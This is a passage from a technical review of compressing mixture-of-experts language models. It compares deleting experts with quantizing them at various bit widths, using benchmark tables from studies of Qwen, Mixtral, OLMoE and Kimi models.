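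The Mixtral results are more suspicious. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that deleting the quarter of its experts with the least total router probability lowered MMLU from 68.5 to 24.6, which is no better than guessing. Deleting a random quarter lowered it only to 52.6. When Lasby and colleagues removed the least frequently used quarter, MMLU fell only from 69.1 to 63.7. Mixtral has a single super expert, and the first study may have deleted it while the second kept it because their calibration texts differed. Losing that expert would probably explain only part of the damage, though. Skipping it raised NLL by 0.48 in Su and colleagues' test, while Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' pruning raised NLL by 1.10.

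An engineer could settle the question for each model by restoring the super expert and deleting another expert from the same layer. Exempting super experts from pruning at the start is just as easy and takes no extra memory, because the engineer can delete other experts instead.

### Recovering lost ability

When Jha kept only a quarter of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's experts, the damage was spread widely. The original model had given the deleted experts only 1.0 percentage point more of its gating weight on problems the pruned model failed than on problems the pruned model solved, and the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. Choosing different experts to keep may therefore recover little. Calibrating on the original model's own answers raised HumanEval+ from 78.7 to 81.7, and protecting the experts most used on general text raised it to 82.9, gains of five and seven problems.

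Fine-tuning recovered somewhat more. Jha had the original model answer the calibration prompts and trained the pruned model to reproduce those answers. The training left the surviving experts fixed and changed only the routers and small additions to other parts of the network, 0.86% of the parameters in total. It took less than three hours on a small computer.

| Measure | Original | Pruned | Pruned and fine-tuned |
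|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.0 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
| MBPP+ | 77.2 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| perplexity on general text | 5.20 | 30.9 | 9.4 |

Across both coding tests, the fine-tuned model solved 43 problems that the pruned model had failed, but failed 24 that the pruned model had solved. This net gain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.027). Jha notes that Martin and colleagues, working on machine translation, had to retrain the whole model after deep pruning because training such a small share of the parameters was not enough.

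A pruned model can also recover some ability during use if it is shown its mistakes. Jha gave each model the input and expected output of a test it had failed, then let it try once more. The pruned model, without fine-tuning, gained 3.9 percentage points more from this than the unpruned 8-bit model.

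## With a fixed amount of memory, is it better to prune or to quantize?

If every expert fits in memory at about 3 bits per weight, quantization usually preserves more ability than deleting some experts and storing the rest at 4 bits. If they only fit at about 2 bits, pruning often preserves more. Pruning also does better when the model has a single known task and the calibration text matches it. Some methods combine the two, deleting a few experts and using the freed memory to store others more precisely.

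### Making the sizes equal

Keeping 75% of the experts at 4 bits uses 0.75 × 4 = 3 bits per original expert weight, the same as storing all of them at 3 bits. Keeping half of them at 4 bits uses 2 bits, the same as storing all of them at 2 bits.

The memory needed for quantization scales slightly favours pruning, because a deleted expert needs no scales. With a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero-point for every 128 weights, each stored weight takes an extra quarter of a bit. Keeping half the experts at 4 bits therefore takes 0.5 × 4.25 = 2.125 bits per original weight, compared with 2.25 for keeping all of them at 2 bits.

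The rest of the model adds a fixed amount. *ProQuant* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for an updated version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its attention weights take 0.48 GB at 4 bits, and the parts left at 16 bits, including the routers, take 1.27 GB. The table applies the paper's formula to four options.

| Experts kept | Bits | Experts with scales (GB) | Everything else (GB) | Total (GB) |
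|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 3 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 13.5 |
| 75% | 4 | 11.6 | 1.8 | 13.3 |
| all | 2 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 4 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 9.5 |

The 2-bit model takes 9.9 GB, well above the 7.6 GB expected from its bit width alone. Comparing pruning and quantization is fair only if both models store their attention weights in the same format.

### A crossover near 3 bits

Jha compared pruning with quantization on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using the full model and the pruned coding model described earlier, which keeps the half of the experts that REAP scored highest on mostly coding text. Jha stored both at several precisions in the formats of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

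| Model | Size (GB) | Average bits per stored weight | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half the experts, 4-bit format | 11.4 | 4.8 | 90.2 | 72.0 |
| full, 2-bit format (IQ2_M) | 13.0 | 2.9 | 89.6 | 73.0 |
| half the experts, 5-bit format | 13.3 | 5.6 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| full, 2-bit format (Q2_K) | 13.5 | 3.0 | 84.8 | 75.4 |
| full, 3-bit format | 17.1 | 3.8 | 89.0 | 77.5 |
| half the experts, 8-bit format | 19.8 | 8.3 | 89.6 | 72.8 |
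| full, 4-bit format | 22.3 | 5.0 | 88.4 | 75.9 |

Only two differences between pruned and full models of similar size are statistically significant. Near 13 GB, the pruned model at 5 bits beat the full model in Q2_K by 6.7 points on HumanEval+ (95% confidence interval 3.0–11.0). Among the larger models, the full model at 3 bits, though 2.6 GB smaller, beat the pruned model at 8 bits by 4.8 points on MBPP+ (2.1–7.7). Those two models tied on HumanEval+.

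Jha advises quantizing to 3 bits first and pruning only if the model is still too large. The advice to quantize first is well supported for this model, because 3-bit quantization did no measurable damage, so pruning had nothing to improve on.

The pruned model's advantage near 13 GB is less certain because it depends on the full model's quantization format. Against the full model in IQ2_M, a smaller format than Q2_K, the pruned model led by only 1.9 points on each test, which could be due to chance.

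The format names also understate the storage used. Dividing file size by the number of parameters gives about 3 bits per weight for the 2-bit versions and 3.8 for the 3-bit version. The crossover therefore lies between about 3 and 3.8 bits per weight of actual storage, and Jha did not test a full model at a true 2 bits.

### Could better pruning change the result?

Jha tried five times to overturn the crossover and set the criterion for failure in advance each time. All five attempts concern models that keep a quarter or three eighths of their experts, so they test whether deeper pruning could beat the full model at 2 bits. They add no evidence about the half-size model's win near 13 GB.

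Two attempts used the improved ways of choosing experts described earlier. The better one raised the quarter-size model's HumanEval+ score only to 82.9, while the full model in the 2-bit IQ2_M format scored 89.6. A model that kept three eighths of its experts scored only 83.5 and used more memory than the 2-bit model.

In the third attempt, Jha measured each expert's importance directly. Jha ran the model 2,000 times with a random half of its experts switched off, and again on the same tokens with the other half off. An expert should be important if the loss is higher when it is off. The measurements were almost pure noise. When Jha split the runs into two groups and picked the top 64 experts per layer from each, the two selections shared 16.7 experts on average, against 16.0 expected by chance. A model pruned this way did not work.

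The fourth, also described earlier, found that the pruned model's failures mostly did not come from losing the particular experts a problem needed.

The last attempt gave each model one round to repair its code using a failed test's expected output. Over the 542 problems in the two tests combined, the full model rose from about 78% to 86.0% at 2 bits and from about 81% to 85.8% at 8 bits. One round of repair closed the 2-bit model's gap, even though it takes 13 GB and the 8-bit model takes 38 GB. The quarter-size pruned model still finished 6.5 points behind the 2-bit model. Programmers rarely know the expected output of every failing case, so repair would probably help less in ordinary work.

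### Three bits for every expert, or four bits for most of them

Quantization also scored higher than pruning on general tests at about 3 bits. Ali and colleagues deleted a quarter of the experts from three smaller models and stored the remaining weights at 4 bits. They compared these with versions that kept every routed expert at 3 bits and everything else at 4. The two versions differed in size by less than 2%, and both were calibrated on general text. The table gives average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests.

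| Model | Original | All experts, 3 bits | 75% of experts, 4 bits, tilted novice | 75% of experts, 4 bits, rerouting | MMLU, tilted novice minus 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 66.8 | 63.3 | 62.0 | 60.7 | −10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.2 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 64.3 | −2.1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 71.5 | 70.3 | 68.6 | 68.0 | −7.2 |

The tilted novice, the small linear correction that stands in for a deleted expert, gave the best pruned version of each of the three models. Each was still less accurate than the 3-bit quantized version, though the difference in average accuracy on DeepSeek-V2-Lite could be due to chance. Most of the loss was in knowledge, as the MMLU column shows. Ali and colleagues note that this agrees with Benazir and colleagues' tests of ten larger models, in which pruning did most of the damage when it was combined with quantization and a compressed key-value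 cache.

This result depends on how the quantized model stores its attention weights and shared experts. When Ali and colleagues rounded those to 3 bits too, the quantized models' scores fell to 62.8, 63.1 and 65.0. The pruned models would then have scored higher on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, although the extra rounding saved only about 0.1 GB. Comparing pruning with a poorly chosen quantized model can therefore make pruning look better than it is.

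Giving some experts more bits than others did not help quantization here. An allocation similar to PMQ's, with 2, 3 or 4 bits per expert, scored 3.1 points below uniform 3-bit experts on OLMoE and 2.0 points below on Moonlight. It gave 2 bits to 79–100% of the experts that pruning would have deleted, so largely the same experts ranked as least important under both methods.

Pruning did better than quantization instead when Ali and colleagues compressed the models for a single task, using GSM8K training problems to choose which experts to prune, fit their replacements and calibrate the quantizer. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 37.2 when pruned with a tilted novice, 32.9 with all experts at 3 bits, and 37.5 uncompressed. Moonlight scored 72.3 when pruned with rerouting, 69.8 when quantized, and 73.8 uncompressed. Both leads over quantization are statistically significant.

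The Moonlight comparison may be unfair to quantization. Between 99 and 132 matrices in the quantized versions received too few GSM8K tokens for GPTQ, so Ali and colleagues had to use plain rounding for them. Pruning probably avoids part of this problem, because it tends to delete the experts that rarely run on the task.

The quantizer's calibration text mattered even more than the choice between the two methods. With the whole model at 3 bits, switching the calibration text from general text to GSM8K problems raised the GSM8K score by 8.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 22.7 on Moonlight. Pruning can therefore look better than it is if only the pruned model is calibrated on task-specific text. This may have helped the pruned model in Jha's test, since Jha used mostly coding text to choose which experts to keep but took the quantized full models from a public release.

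### Two bits for every expert, or four bits for half of them

At about 2 bits, pruning had a much larger lead in Ali and colleagues' tests. OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight scored 45.7, 41.1 and 39.2 when quantized to 2 bits throughout. Guessing would score about 40.5. The same models scored 52.4, 59.9 and 61.2 with half their experts kept at 4 bits and each deleted expert replaced by a tilted novice. These pruned models were at most 5% larger than the 2-bit ones.

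But the quantized models also had 2-bit attention weights, and Ali and colleagues did not test 2-bit experts with 4-bit attention. Results from another model suggest that the precision of the attention weights matters a great deal. When Chen, Yan and colleagues quantized the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B to 2 bits and its attention weights to 4 bits, its average score on five multiple-choice tests fell only from 75.9 to 72.2.

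Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026) ran a fairer test at this size in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*. They compressed only the experts of Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and 384 routed experts per layer. The developers released the model with 4-bit experts, so REAP could delete half of them without rounding the others further. GSQ, which learns how to round each weight, instead stored every expert at 2 bits.

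Lee and colleagues' own method, MoESQ, keeps every expert but deletes half of the weights inside it. It divides each group of eight weights into four adjacent pairs and keeps two of the pairs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can skip the deleted weights. The remaining weights are stored in the 4-bit format NVFP4, so they take up an average of 2 bits per original weight. Recording which pairs were kept adds 0.5 bits and the scales add 0.25, for a total of 2.75 bits.

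| Format of the experts | Bits per original expert weight | Average accuracy on six tests | Output tokens per second | Seconds to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original, 4-bit integers | 4.50 | 82.43 | 2,108 | 7.3 |
| all experts, 2-bit integers (GSQ) | 2.13 | 77.66 | 3,811 | 4.6 |
| half the experts, 4-bit integers (REAP) | 2.25 | 80.77 | 3,190 | 5.4 |
| all experts, half the weights, NVFP4 (MoESQ) | 2.75 | 79.21 | 8,983 | 2.1 |
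| all experts, all weights, NVFP4 | 4.50 | 81.90 | 7,619 | 2.5 |

Pruning beat 2-bit quantization by 3.1 points at nearly the same size. It also beat MoESQ, which needs 22% more memory for the experts. The pruned model kept most of its general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling only from 89.5 to 87.7.

This is surprising because the earlier Kimi-K2 lost almost 14 points on multiple-choice tests when Lasby and colleagues removed half its experts after calibrating on code and tool use. Lee and colleagues report calibrating every method on the same mixture, with 45% educational web text and 45% worked reasoning, which may explain why pruning removed less knowledge in their experiments.

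The six general tests don't cover long reasoning, which compression can harm more. On three harder reasoning tests, MoESQ retained 91.4% of the original model's score, compared with 96.1% on the six. Lee and colleagues did not report the pruned or 2-bit models' scores on the harder tests, so pruning's lead may not extend to them.

### Where the speed comes from

Lee and colleagues measured the speeds on eight B200 GPUs handling 500 requests at once. MoESQ was 2.8 times as fast as the pruned model, mostly because it uses NVFP4, which needs no unpacking on these chips. Deleting weights explains only a small part of the advantage, since MoESQ was 18% faster than the unpruned model in NVFP4, which produced 7,619 tokens per second.

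Pruning made the model 51% faster than the original with 4-bit integers. Some speedup is expected at this batch size, because each of the original's experts processes only about 10 tokens at a time. Pruning also raised the key-value cache capacity from 1.05 to 1.63 million tokens. The test needed only 256,000, but a service with longer texts or more users could benefit from the extra capacity.

An engineer could also prune half the experts and store the rest in NVFP4. This would take 2.25 bits per original weight, the same as the pruned integer model, and should run faster, but Lee and colleagues did not test it.

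### Pruning a quantized model

Pruning can come before or after quantization. Lasby and colleagues point out that deleting experts from a quantized model requires no new rounding, because each surviving expert keeps its integers and scales. Merging experts creates new weights, which need new scales. Their Kimi-K2 scores come from a W4A16 model pruned this way, and their Qwen3-Coder-480B scores from a pruned 8-bit floating-point model.

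Quantizing a model after pruning it can undo part of the gain from a good replacement for the deleted experts. Ali and colleagues quantized their pruned models to 3 and 4 bits and checked whether each replacement still beat a constant. The tilted novice's advantage showed no detectable change in 11 of 12 settings, while rerouting's advantage shrank in 11 of 12, significantly in five. This may be because rerouting sends all of a token's work through quantized experts, whereas the constants and tilted novices stay at 16 bits. They did not test this explanation.

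### Zero bits for some experts

ProQuant decides for each expert whether to delete it or store it in 2 or 3 bits. It first estimates the cost of storing expert $i$ in $b$ bits:

$$C_i(b) = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) - \hat{E}_i^{(b)}(x) \rVert$$

Here $X_i$ is the set of calibration tokens routed to expert $i$, and $\hat{E}_i^{(b)}$ is the expert's $b$-bit version. Zero bits means deletion, so $\hat{E}_i^{(0)}(x) = 0$ and the cost becomes the REAP score. An optimization program then finds the assignment that minimizes total cost while fitting the memory budget and leaving at least $k$ experts in each layer.

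Suppose two experts share 3 bits. Storing the first at 2 bits adds 3 units of error, and storing it at 3 bits adds 1. Storing the second at 1 bit adds 1.5 units, and deleting it adds 2. Keeping both, with the first at 2 bits and the second at 1 bit, adds 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 units of error. Deleting the second and storing the first at 3 bits adds 1 + 2 = 3.

Chen, Yan and colleagues rule out 1-bit experts because the extra error from 1-bit rounding in the first layer remained visible in later layers, unlike the errors from 2 to 4 bits. In their test, they rounded the first layer's experts to different widths and all later experts to 2 bits.

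The method was tested on two models, with 4-bit attention weights and general web text for calibration. Each score is an average over six tests, including mathematics, science and tool use, in which the models write their answers. The last column gives the best score from three methods that vary the bit width between experts (PMQ, MxMoE and GEMQ).

| Model (original score) | Average bits per expert weight | Size (GB) | ProQuant | All experts at 2 bits | Best mixed-precision rival |
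|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (80.9) | 2.5 | 11.7 | 78.5 | – | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (80.9) | 2.0 | 9.9 | 74.5 | 68.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (80.9) | 1.5 | 8.1 | 67.3 | – | 30.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (87.3) | 2.5 | 14.3 | 83.5 | – | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (87.3) | 2.0 | 12.3 | 78.3 | 76.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (87.3) | 1.5 | 10.2 | 60.9 | – | 41.4 |

At an average of 2 bits, deleting one expert frees enough memory to raise two others from 2 bits to 3. This trade raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by 5.9 points compared with keeping every expert at 2 bits. ProQuant also includes a tuning step, but without it the score was still between 74.0 and 75.0, so the allocation produced the gain. Even with deletions limited to 10% of the experts in each layer, the score was 74.4. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the whole method gained only 1.5 points.

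Chen, Yan and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from avoiding 1-bit experts rather than from pruning itself. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, allowing 1, 2 or 3 bits per expert gave a score of 68.5, and also allowing experts to be deleted lowered it to 67.0. But the version with every expert at 2 bits has no 1-bit experts either, and it still scored more than five points lower than the pruned version, so pruning itself seems to help on that model.

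The mixed-precision rivals did worse than the uniform model, which gives every expert 2 bits, although PMQ had beaten uniform 2-bit quantization on Mixtral in the multiple-choice tests described earlier. These results may differ because of the kind of test. On Qwen3-30B-A3B at 2 bits, the three rivals averaged 72.8 on multiple-choice tests, slightly above both ProQuant and the uniform model. Yet they solved only 13–18% of MATH-500 problems, while the uniform model solved 76% and ProQuant 90%. None of the six written tests covers programming, so ProQuant may still lose coding ability, which pruning on web text destroyed in other studies.

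### Do routers or outliers explain these results?

These comparisons measure total quality, and none of them counts expert shifts or restores the original routes. Ali and colleagues kept the routers at 16 bits in every version, as did Chen, Yan and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues did not compress them. Rounding the routers' own weights therefore cannot explain which method did better in those studies, but errors from earlier layers could still have changed the routes in both pruned and quantized models.

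ProQuant's tuning step rescales the elements of the normalized token vector to suit the quantized experts. It then corrects the router by dividing the matching weights by the same factors, so that the rescaling does not change the logits. At an average of 1.5 bits, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 64.8 without tuning, 65.9 with the rescaling alone and 67.3 with both the rescaling and the router correction. The correction only prevents routing changes caused by the tuning, so the 1.4 points it adds do not measure how much quantization lowered the score by changing the routing.

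The evidence on outliers is mostly about super experts. Ali and colleagues found none in OLMoE or Moonlight, so losing a super expert cannot explain why pruning did worse than 3-bit quantization on those models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, skipping one super expert lowered average accuracy by 5.2 points, while perplexity rose only from 9.45 to 9.76. Pruning and 3-bit quantization differed by only 0.8 points on that model, so the result could depend on whether the chosen pruning score removes that expert. None of these studies tested a 2-bit model with its super experts stored at 16 bits. That test would show how much of the loss at 2 bits comes from outliers.
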